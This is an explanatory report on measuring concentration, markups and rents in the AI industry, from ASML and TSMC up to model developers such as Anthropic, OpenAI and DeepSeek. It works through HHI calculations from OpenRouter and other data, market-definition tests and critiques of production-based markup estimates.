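# Measuring market power and rents among frontier AI developers

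## Market power, rent and the layers of the AI industry

A firm has market power if it can charge more than the cost of supplying one more unit, and keep doing so for some time, without losing its customers to rivals. The firms of interest here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available, and the chip makers and cloud companies that supply them. Few firms can afford to train such a model, and fewer still make the chips for it. In July 2024 the competition authorities of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union issued a joint statement that listed concentrated control of inputs among their concerns (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*).

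However, a small number of sellers, prices well above cost, and income that exceeds every cost are three different things that are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires knowing who sells what to whom in this industry and exactly what economists mean by cost.

### The chain of sellers

Several companies share in the price of a chatbot's answer. The customer pays the company that runs the application. Unless that company has its own model, it pays a developer by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The developer pays a cloud company for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. The cloud company buys chips from a designer, the designer pays a factory to make them, and the factory buys its machines from toolmakers. Economists call the sellers closer to the toolmakers upstream and those closer to the customer downstream.

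ASML, a Dutch company, is at the upstream end. Its lithography machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines too, but OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes ASML as the only firm to have commercialised the kind that the newest chips require. Its main customer for AI purposes is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2024 TSMC held about 90% of contracts for the most advanced chips, and its leadership put its technology behind 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Samsung and Intel are the other firms with advanced factories. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

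Nvidia leads in chip design and leaves manufacturing to firms like TSMC. In November 2026 it supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The OECD puts its 2025 share at more than 80%, but counts only the graphics processors (GPUs) that customers use for AI, which excludes Google's in-house chips, the TPUs. The research group Epoch AI lists Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the other large designers. AMD and Google were already winning over Nvidia customers before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn of 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

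The next layer is the cloud. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure of all kinds, AI or not, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26% of that, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Specialists such as CoreWeave rent out little besides AI compute. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than the cloud shares suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

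The model developers come next. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba and DeepSeek in China; Mistral in France; and many smaller ones. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models for tasks like reasoning and coding in April 2026, of which eight offered the best quality available at some price. Some developers, Chinese ones in particular, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so any company with the hardware can serve them. Applications are the last layer, and they range from ChatGPT and coding assistants to the software that a bank builds for its own staff.

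Many of the largest AI firms operate in several layers of the industry. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts how many of five layers (compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) each of the 20 largest AI firms was active in, either selling to others or building for its own use. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were present in most or all of them. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix were more specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic, in that count, sold little compute or cloud capacity to others. But by the third quarter of 2026, Synergy ranked Anthropic among the ten largest cloud sellers, with a 2% share, along with SpaceX, which had bought xAI and held 3%.

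Google spans the layers of the industry most fully. It designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications built on them. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, thanks to its own chips. It also supplies its competitors. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPU chips, Oracle agreed to offer them, and Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing tied roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments to them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which traced links among some 9,700 organisations in public documents, describes the industry as a network because a company can be another's supplier, customer and rival at once.

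This kind of integration makes costs harder to measure. Nvidia sells chips to Oracle at a price that somebody may be able to find out. But Google's chip designers supply its model builders without a market price, so an outsider estimating what Gemini costs to run has to guess what the chips are worth.

### The cost of a model and the cost of an answer

A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times to answer requests, which is called inference. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs into a large fixed cost for initial training, a much smaller fixed cost each time somebody adapts the model to a field such as health care, and a low variable cost for running it.

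These figures date from 2024 and are now out of date, but they show how large the cost of training a model is relative to the cost of running it. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and such estimates usually omit the trial runs that precede the final one. OpenAI was charging $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from GPT-4o, which was close to the estimated cost of producing them. At that price, the Gemini Ultra training run cost as much as 13 trillion tokens of output, though this comparison combines figures from two companies. Spending on compute for frontier models had been tripling every year.

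The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but the bill for a finished job can still rise because AI agents use so many more tokens per task. Developers spend heavily before the first sale and little on each sale after it. This cost pattern underlies the worry that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

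### Markup, rent and quasi-rent

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit of output. Training does not enter into it, since the developer has paid for the training whether or not another customer turns up. The markup is price divided by marginal cost:

markup = P / MC

The Lerner index, which takes its name from the economist Abba Lerner, expresses the same gap as a share of the price:

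L = (P − MC) / P = 1 − 1 / markup

The Lerner index is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible relative to price. If the price is 50% above marginal cost, a markup of 1.5, the index is one third.

The marginal cost of an AI answer depends on whether the developer has spare chips and on the period considered. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If some of those chips are idle, one more answer costs OpenAI almost nothing, because the lease payment is due anyway. If all of them are busy, one more answer displaces another customer's or slows down a training run, and its cost is the value of the displaced work. Over a year or two, OpenAI needs more chips to serve more customers, so the cost of an answer includes leasing them. Anyone who reports a markup for a developer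 has chosen one of these costs, knowingly or not, and the choice can change the result greatly. A price of $3 is a markup of 3 if marginal cost is $1, and a markup of 30 if it is ten cents.

Outsiders seldom see marginal cost, so they tend to use the gross margin, which is revenue minus the accounting cost of goods sold, as a share of revenue. The gross margin equals the Lerner index only if the cost of goods sold per unit equals marginal cost. It also depends heavily on how accountants classify costs. A developer that books the computing for its free users as marketing shows a higher gross margin than an otherwise identical one that books it as a cost of goods sold.

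Rent, in the economists' sense, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, after all costs, including the cost of capital. Suppose investors have put $1 billion into a developer and could have earned 10% elsewhere. If the developer makes an accounting profit of $50 million for the year, that is $50 million less than the $100 million they could have earned, so the rent is negative. Quasi-rent is income above running costs that repays an investment already made. Once the money is spent, quasi-rent looks like rent, because the developer would keep serving its model even if that income shrank to very little. But no developer would train the next model without expecting to earn it.

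An invented example shows how these quantities come apart. A model costs $1 billion to train, with the return that investors require included. It costs $1 per unit to serve, where a unit might be a million tokens, and it sells at $3. Every unit therefore brings in $2 over its serving cost. If the developer sells Q units before a better model displaces this one, then

rent = ($3 − $1) × Q − $1 billion

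which comes to zero at 500 million units.

| Units sold | Revenue | Serving cost | Surplus over serving cost | Markup | Lerner index | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | 3 | 0.67 | −$0.6 billion |
| 500 million | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | 3 | 0.67 | +$3 billion |

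At 200 million units, the whole surplus of $0.4 billion is quasi-rent, and it repays less than half of the investment. At 2 billion units, the first $1 billion of the surplus is quasi-rent and the other $3 billion is rent. The markup is 3 in both cases, so a regulator who knew only the markup could not tell a failing developer from a very lucrative one. A markup above 1 also does not show by itself that customers pay too much, because at a price of $1, equal to marginal cost, the developer would recover none of its spending on training.

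Two things complicate filling in such a table for a real company. First, the number of units depends on how long the model stays saleable, and the OECD finds that a model remains among the best for its price for only a few months. Second, if the developer with $3 billion of apparent rent has to spend it all on the next model just to keep its customers, that money is better thought of as a cost of staying in business.

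### Concentration, markups and rents apart

Concentration describes how a market is divided among its sellers. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Small changes to the example can produce high concentration, high markups or high rents, each without the other two.

Suppose first that two developers train equally good models, at $1 billion each, and split the market. The HHI is 5,000, which is very high. Yet each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to the marginal cost of $1. The markup is then 1, and each developer loses the full $1 billion it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to this, because many observers believed the leading labs' prices barely covered their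 variable costs.

Now suppose there are twenty developers, each with a model that suits some customers, such as lawyers or Japanese speakers, better than any other does. Each can charge $3 without losing those customers. Newcomers keep entering while they expect a profit, until each developer sells only 500 million units. The HHI is only 500 and the markup is 3, but no developer earns any rent.

Rents can arise without high markups or market concentration. Suppose a hundred small data-centre owners each have a contract for cheap hydroelectric power that lets them supply 100 million units of computing at $1 each, including capital costs. Beyond that amount, each must buy grid power, which raises the cost to $3 a unit. If demand is strong enough that all of them use some grid power, the price settles at $3. Price then equals marginal cost, so the markup is 1, and the HHI is 100. Yet each owner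 earns $200 million of rent on the units made with cheap power. If the dam's owner raises its charges when the contracts expire, the rent goes to the dam's owner instead. Scarce chips or grid connections could also create rents in this way.

Concentration is still informative, but the reason for it matters. Drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, Akimitsu points out that a few firms may hold most of a market because competition has weakened, or because they were more efficient and won the customers.

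The standard methods measure different things. Market shares measure concentration. Estimates from production costs compare a firm's output with its spending on inputs to calculate a markup. Estimates from demand start with the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price rises by 1%, and use it to calculate what the Lerner index would be if the firm set its price to maximize profit. Accounts show the gross margin directly, but calculating a markup from them requires an assumption about marginal cost. Measuring rent requires subtracting all costs, including training and the return on capital, from a company's revenue over a period that covers more than one generation of models.

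## Measuring concentration with market shares

Market shares are the easiest of these measures to collect, because they require no knowledge of anyone's costs. With each firm's share s in percent, the HHI is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the large firms. A firm with 40% of a market contributes 1,600 points, whereas forty firms with 1% each contribute 40 points together. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

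US antitrust agencies use the index mainly to screen mergers. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800 (about five and a half equal firms), down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The merging firms can rebut this presumption, and it does not apply to a firm that grows without buying its rivals.

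### From models to lithography machines

Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry, using figures available in July 2026, mostly from market-research firms. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to more than 400 models through a single interface and publishes data on which ones they use.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
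|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Further upstream, Akimitsu calculates the index from countries' market shares instead of firms'. China makes about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need, so the index for gallium is 9,804.

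Sources often group the small firms together as "others". Akimitsu keeps this remainder in the market total but does not square it, which amounts to assuming that it consists of countless tiny firms. Each index is therefore a lower bound, but the error is usually small. The index of 8,100 for packaging is TSMC's 90% share squared, and it would be 8,200 if a single rival had the other 10%. OpenRouter's shares of requests for the week of 19 October 2026 allow a similar check on models. The squared shares of the nine developers it names add up to about 1,630. The others had 8.3% together, and none can have had more than the smallest named share, 1.8%, so they could add at most 15 points.

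Akimitsu concludes that public debate about concentration in AI has focused on models, the least concentrated layer. The high figures upstream support the claim that other layers are more concentrated. The evidence that concentration among models is low is largely the figure of 1,150, which Akimitsu labels a proxy and which depends a great deal on what one counts.

### Tokens and dollars

In June 2026 a token of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost 125 times as much as one from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. A developer's share of tokens can therefore be very different from its share of spending. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) gives the list prices of nine leading models and the number of tokens each processed on OpenRouter in the week to 11 June. The table below groups the models by developer and shows estimated customer spending,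 assuming nine input tokens for every output token and no discounts.

| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of tokens | Spending ($ millions) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.34 | 45.0% | 1.19 | 5.8% |
| MiniMax | 2.71 | 22.8% | 1.06 | 5.1% |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 22.4% | 14.28 | 69.1% |
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 3.3% | 2.93 | 14.1% |
| Moonshot | 0.30 | 2.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Z.ai | 0.26 | 2.2% | 0.31 | 1.5% |
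| Google | 0.21 | 1.8% | 0.63 | 3.0% |
| **HHI** | | **3,070** | | **5,040** |

The four Chinese developers, which publish their models' weights, have 73% of the tokens and 14% of the spending. DeepSeek contributes about 2,020 of the 3,070 points in the token index, and Anthropic about 4,770 of the 5,040 in the spending index. The spending index would still fall between 4,900 and 5,300 if all tokens were input or all were output, so the assumed mix hardly matters. Both indices are too high for the platform as a whole because the table leaves out hundreds of smaller models.

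Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's records of actual payments to do the calculation for every developer. For the week of 13 April 2026, they found an index of 1,117 for tokens (close to Akimitsu's figure), 1,565 for requests and 3,436 for dollars. The token index is equivalent to about nine equal-sized firms, and the dollar index to fewer than three. Open-weight models had 48.4% of the tokens but 15.3% of the spending. Since the first week of 2024, the token index had fallen by 26%, while the dollar index had risen by 72%.

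Vercel, a software company, runs a rival gateway to OpenRouter with a similar pattern. Open-weight models had 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending there in July 2026, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.

The token index has since risen too. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that two DeepSeek models handled 80.5 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The square of that 38% share, about 1,470, exceeds Akimitsu's entire index for models four months earlier.

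Spending is usually a better measure of market power than token counts. Tokens are not a uniform good, because models split text differently and some are wordier than others. Agents also inflate the count by repeatedly rereading their own work, and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of the tokens sent in November to them. Some of the most-used models are free, so they add tokens but no revenue. Token shares do show, as dollar shares do not, that buyers use cheap models on a very large scale. Some of Anthropic's customers could switch to those models if it raised its prices.

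Most companies buy directly from developers or cloud companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts Anthropic at 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, which gives an index of at least 2,770. These shares appear to come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI led with 50%, while Anthropic had 12% and Google 7%. Those shares give an index of at least 2,690, close to the 2025 minimum.

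### Users, releases, downloads and chips

Shares of users are hard to use in the index because one customer can use several models. If 80 people out of 100 use one chatbot and 60 use another, the shares add up to 140%. Rescaling them to 100% counts someone who tries a chatbot once a week the same as someone who works with it all day. Overlap is common on OpenRouter, where Borri and colleagues found that 70% of accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. OpenRouter does not publish shares by user.

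Another approach is to count the models that each developer releases. Using Epoch AI's data, Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for frontier models in 2025, which corresponds to about twenty developers with equal shares. This measures how many organisations can build such a model, but it indicates little about sales, since a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of customers.

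Grouping the same releases by country gives an index of 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. These figures differ from the developer index partly because the square of a sum of shares is larger than the sum of their squares, so grouping developers always raises the index. The 2026 figure also covers only 23 models, released up to July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which implies an index of about 4,040. If the 23 models of 2026 were random draws from the 2025 mix, the small sample alone would raise the expected index to about 4,300. Concentration by country is high on any of these figures, but the rise above 5,000 is weak evidence of a trend. Developers, rather than countries, set prices, and the country index treats DeepSeek and Alibaba as one seller even though they compete for customers.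 The index is more useful for asking which governments could restrict access to frontier models.

Downloads are another possible unit for measuring the market shares of open-weight models, which people can run without paying the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day. Many of its results also exclude models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities began to publish adapted models, and in 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained share.

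Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten leading publishers contribute only about 460 points to the index. But the largest of them, with 16.4% of downloads, is a community that repackages other developers' models, so crediting its downloads to the original developers could raise the figure. Downloads also don't show how much a model is used, since a single download may serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

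Compute is the scarce input, so its ownership may matter more for the future than current sales do. Epoch AI's figure of 71% for the combined compute share of Google and four other American companies implies an index of at least 1,010, the value if all five held equal shares. The true index is higher because Google held more than the others. However, owners rent out much of their compute, so a developer such as OpenAI can use a great deal while owning little.

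| Unit | Market and date | HHI by firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | OpenRouter, 16–22 November 2026 | at least 1,470 |
| Requests | OpenRouter, week of 19 October 2026 | about 1,630 |
| Spending | OpenRouter, week of 13 April 2026 | 3,436 |
| Spending | Businesses, 2025 | at least 2,770 |
| Releases | Frontier models, 2025 | about 490 |
| Downloads | New open models, year to August 2025 | at least 460 |
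| Compute owned | World, end of 2025 | at least 1,010 |

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter warns that its rankings do not describe the whole market and exclude use of a developer's own service. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that the data omit two large groups, people who use consumer products such as ChatGPT and big companies that negotiate their own contracts. Until recently, the platform was also small next to direct sales. OpenAI's own service for software developers averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or about 60 trillion a week, according to a16z's *State of AI*, whereas OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion in the first week of December. By late November 2026, OpenRouter was processing 250 trillion a week.

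Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carried about 2% of the world's tokens in the spring of 2026. A developer with 19% of the platform therefore got less than 0.4% of world usage through it, so OpenRouter's shares can hardly affect a worldwide index. Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, and Borri and colleagues put the world total at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion. Google's share would then be between 46% and 64%, which alone would add 2,100 to 4,100 points to the index. The world was therefore probably above the 1,800 line when measured by tokens, even though OpenRouter was well below it. This calculation is rough because the world total is a guess based partly on Google's number, and Google's count covers all its own products as well as what it sells to others.

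The kind of customer matters as well as the number. OpenRouter charges a small fee on top of the developer's price and lets customers switch models by changing one line of code. A company that has settled on one developer has little reason to pay for that. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it over-represents models that are hard to get elsewhere. Both effects inflate small developers' shares, which suggests that 1,150 is too low. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, call the platform's data representative, but they work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, and the amount the data leaves out is evidence against their claim.

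The direction of the bias may vary from place to place. Chinese developers also sell directly at home, and counting those sales would add large competitors to the world total and reduce the American firms' shares. So 1,150 is best read as the concentration of one contested part of the market in one week of July.

### Where the market ends

Calculating any of these shares requires defining a market. Antitrust agencies define markets with a standard method, the hypothetical monopolist test. They ask whether a single firm that controlled every product in the proposed market would profit from a small but lasting price rise, typically 5% for at least a year. If it would, the products form a market, because too few customers have a good alternative. If not, the agency adds the products that customers would turn to and repeats the test.

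The earlier invented model, which costs $1 to serve and sells at $3, shows how the sums work. A 5% rise takes the price to $3.15 and the surplus on each unit from $2 to $2.15. The monopolist gains if it keeps more than 2/2.15 of its sales, or 93%. In general, a price rise of x pays if

share of sales lost < x / (x + L)

where L is the Lerner index before the rise. With x = 0.05 and L = 0.67, the limit is 7%.

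Frontier models pass the test if a monopolist over all of them could raise prices by 5% without losing more than 7% of its sales as customers switched to older or cheap open-weight models or stopped buying. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 1% higher price goes with about 0.7% lower usage for a typical model on OpenRouter. At that rate, a single seller would lose about 3.5% of its sales after a 5% rise. A monopolist would lose even less, because some of the departing customers would choose another of its models. On this estimate, frontier models would pass comfortably. But the estimate compares expensive models with cheap ones, and expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture, so the true response is probably stronger. The elasticity for frontier models as a group would have to reach about 1.4 to make the price rise unprofitable.

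The answer probably also depends on the task. In programming, Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model's share of tokens halves in about nine weeks as newer models arrive, so programmers evidently value the latest capability. They find no such decline in translation, which suggests that an older or cheaper model is good enough. "Frontier models" may therefore be a reasonable market definition for programming but not for translation. Narrower markets can also look far more concentrated. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives Anthropic 32% of businesses' use of models through developers' interfaces, but 54% of AI programming tools, a share that alone adds about 2,900 points to the concentration index.

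Chips raise the same issue. Akimitsu uses a share of 86% for Nvidia, which contributes about 7,400 points to the index. The OECD's figure of 80% contributes 6,400. If Google's in-house chips are counted, Nvidia's share is three-fifths and contributes only 3,600. Whether those chips belong in the market depends on whether Nvidia's customers can buy or rent them, as OpenAI plans to do.

The test has two known weaknesses that matter for AI. A 5% price rise on a free chatbot leaves the price at zero, so an agency has to ask instead about a small loss of quality, such as more advertising or tighter usage limits. And if sellers already charge as much as customers will bear, a further rise will be unprofitable, and the test will wrongly include poor substitutes in the market. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case in which du Pont escaped a monopoly finding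 because the court counted other wrapping materials as competitors to its cellophane.

Findings about concentration in the wider economy have also depended on how markets are defined. Akimitsu cites research by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that found US concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Benkard and colleagues found that the median index for narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

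### Why concentration is not market power

As Akimitsu recounts, the economists Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned in 2019 against going back to inferring market power directly from concentration, and called for studies of particular industries instead. Chad Syverson stressed that the conclusion depends on how market power is defined and measured. Both warnings add to Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms also win market share.

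One textbook model does connect the index to markups. If firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition, then

average Lerner index = (HHI / 10,000) / price elasticity of market demand

where the average weights each firm by its share. At an elasticity of 1, the April token index of 1,117 implies a markup of about 1.13, and the dollar index of 3,436 implies about 1.52. But if the same firms compete on price and have capacity to spare, the markup is 1 whether there are two of them or twenty, as in the earlier example of two equal developers. The index therefore yields a markup only after somebody has assumed how the firms compete. It also treats Google and Anthropic as independent, although Google owns part of Anthropic.

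Akimitsu accepts these cautions in general but argues that they matter less upstream. The dispute is usually about how broadly to define the market, but a chip maker that needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography can buy only from ASML, so the boundary is clear and a high index reflects a real bottleneck. This argument is convincing for lithography but less so for packaging, where the 90% refers to CoWoS, TSMC's own process. A market defined around one firm's process will show that firm as dominant almost by definition. TSMC's power in packaging depends on how easily chip designers could switch to a rival process such as Intel's.

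The reply also settles only the market's boundaries. Akimitsu acknowledges that a seller with a high share may be unable to raise its price if entry is easy or its customers are powerful. Entry into lithography is plainly hard, but TSMC buys a large part of what ASML sells, which gives it bargaining power.

The damage a price rise can do downstream also depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs. If an input makes up a fraction θ of the cost of a product, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a doubling of its price would hardly matter, though losing the supply could stop production. By contrast, Epoch AI, which Akimitsu cites, attributes 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre to servers, so a 10% rise in server prices would raise that cost by about 6%.

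## Estimating markups from production costs

The production approach infers a firm's markup from its spending on inputs, assuming that the firm minimizes its costs. Unlike market shares, it doesn't require defining a market or assuming how firms compete. Robert Hall devised the approach for whole industries in 1988, and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski extended it to individual firms in 2012. It has since produced some of the most widely cited and disputed estimates of market power in the United States.

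### From cost minimisation to a markup

For example, a factory might have revenue of $100 million and spend $50 million on materials. Its plant is already built, so this year it can make more only by buying more materials. If 1% more materials, at a cost of $0.5 million, would raise output by 0.8%, then raising output by 1% would cost $0.5 million / 0.8, or $0.625 million. That extra output is worth $1 million at the current price, so the markup is 1 / 0.625, or 1.6.

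To put this generally, let the firm buy a quantity V of the input at a price P_V and make a quantity Q of output, which it sells at a price P. One more unit of the input costs P_V and adds ∂Q/∂V units of output, so the cost of one more unit of output is

MC = P_V / (∂Q/∂V)

The output elasticity θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input:

θ = (∂Q/∂V) × (V / Q)

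Combining the two gives MC = P_V V / (θQ). Dividing the price by this marginal cost gives

markup = P / MC = θ × PQ / (P_V V) = θ / α

where α is the input's share of revenue, P_V V / PQ. In the factory, θ is 0.8 and α is 0.5.

Cost minimisation matters because a firm usually has several adjustable inputs. If an extra dollar spent on labour added more output than an extra dollar spent on materials, the firm could save money by shifting spending towards labour. Once it has made all such savings, its marginal cost is the same whichever input it expands, so estimates based on any adjustable input should give the same markup.

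To use the formula, an economist first chooses an input that the firm can adjust freely within the period, usually a year. Materials often qualify, but buildings do not. Estimating θ is the hard step. It requires regressing output on the chosen input and capital, all in logarithms, across many firms. A simple regression tends to overstate θ, because firms that expect to be unusually productive also buy more inputs. Economists usually correct for this by assuming that more productive firms invest more, and using investment as a proxy for productivity, which they cannot observe directly. The economist then divides θ by α, which comes from the company's accounts.

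### The rise in American markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) applied this method to listed US companies from 1955 to 2016. Such companies are few but large, and employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. The paper used the cost of goods sold, which combines materials, production labour and energy, as the adjustable input. It estimated elasticities separately for each broad sector, let them change over time, and weighted each firm's markup by its sales.

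The average markup rose to 1.34 in the 1960s, fell to 1.21 in 1980 and rose to 1.61 in 2016. The pattern was similar with the elasticity fixed at 0.85 for every firm and year, so most of the increase came from sales growing faster than the cost of goods sold. At that elasticity, a firm's markup rises from 1.21 to 1.61 if its cost of goods sold falls from 70% of revenue to 53%.

The increase was confined to the top of the distribution. The median markup did not change between 1980 and 2016, but the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. Sales also moved towards firms that already had high markups, which raised the average further.

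A high markup may only cover high overheads, such as the training costs of the developer in the earlier example. De Loecker and colleagues therefore also calculated profit after overheads and the cost of capital. They found that this profit rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016.

### Which firms and which expenses to count

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, tried to reproduce these results and found that the original article's code dropped 27% of the observations for unstated reasons. Most of the dropped observations lacked a figure for selling, general and administrative expenses, which the formula does not require. US accounting rules do not require companies to report that figure separately, and Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS are among those that have not always done so. Firms without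 the figure tended to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out exaggerated the increase in markups.

With the missing firms restored, the average still reached about the same level in 2016, but almost all the increase came from finance and insurance. The data count a lender's interest income as sales but usually leave its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. This is how the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without financial firms, the average rose only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016, and existing firms' markups fell on average.

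De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that outliers in pharmaceuticals drove these findings. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire pharmaceutical industry, and the results hardly changed. Their argument seems stronger, since their test does not require judging which firms are outliers. The finding about the top firms, which is the part of the original result most relevant to a company like Nvidia, has held up better. In the full sample without finance, the highest markups still rose, though by about half as much as in the original article.

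James Traina objected in 2018 to the choice of input because the cost of goods sold leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising, sales staff and management. These expenses had grown relative to the cost of goods sold, and when Traina counted both as variable costs, the average markup rose only modestly. A firm that shifts spending from manufacturing to marketing has a higher markup in the original calculation, even if its price and total costs don't change.

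De Loecker and colleagues acknowledge that overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total cost, but find that markups rose by more than enough to cover them. They also try a version of the method that treats overheads as a separate input to production. The matter is hard to settle with published accounts, because they put sales commissions, which rise with each sale, on the same line as head-office rent, which does not.

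### Sales in place of output

Steve Bond, Arshia Hashemi, Greg Kaplan and Piotr Zoch raised a more basic problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). The elasticity θ is defined for the quantity of output, but company accounts report sales in dollars. If a regression uses sales in place of quantity, price differences end up in its error term. De Loecker and colleagues proposed using market shares to control for prices, but Benkard and colleagues found no such controls in the code for the main estimates.

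This matters because a firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand for its product, as a positive number. A 1% increase in the quantity sold then raises revenue by only (1 − 1/ε)%. When the firm sets the price that maximises its profit, the Lerner index equals 1/ε, so 1 − 1/ε equals 1 / markup. Hence

revenue elasticity = θ / markup = α

Dividing the revenue elasticity by α gives 1, whatever the true markup is. In the factory, 1% more materials raises output by 0.8% but revenue by only 0.5%, and materials are 50% of revenue. An economist who mistook the revenue elasticity for the output elasticity would conclude that the factory had no market power, although its markup is 1.6.

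Actual estimates differ from 1, partly because the regression assigns one elasticity to a whole sector while α varies from firm to firm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (2026), Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti concluded that finding the average level of markups requires data on prices, but that estimates from sales data can still measure trends and differences between firms reasonably well.

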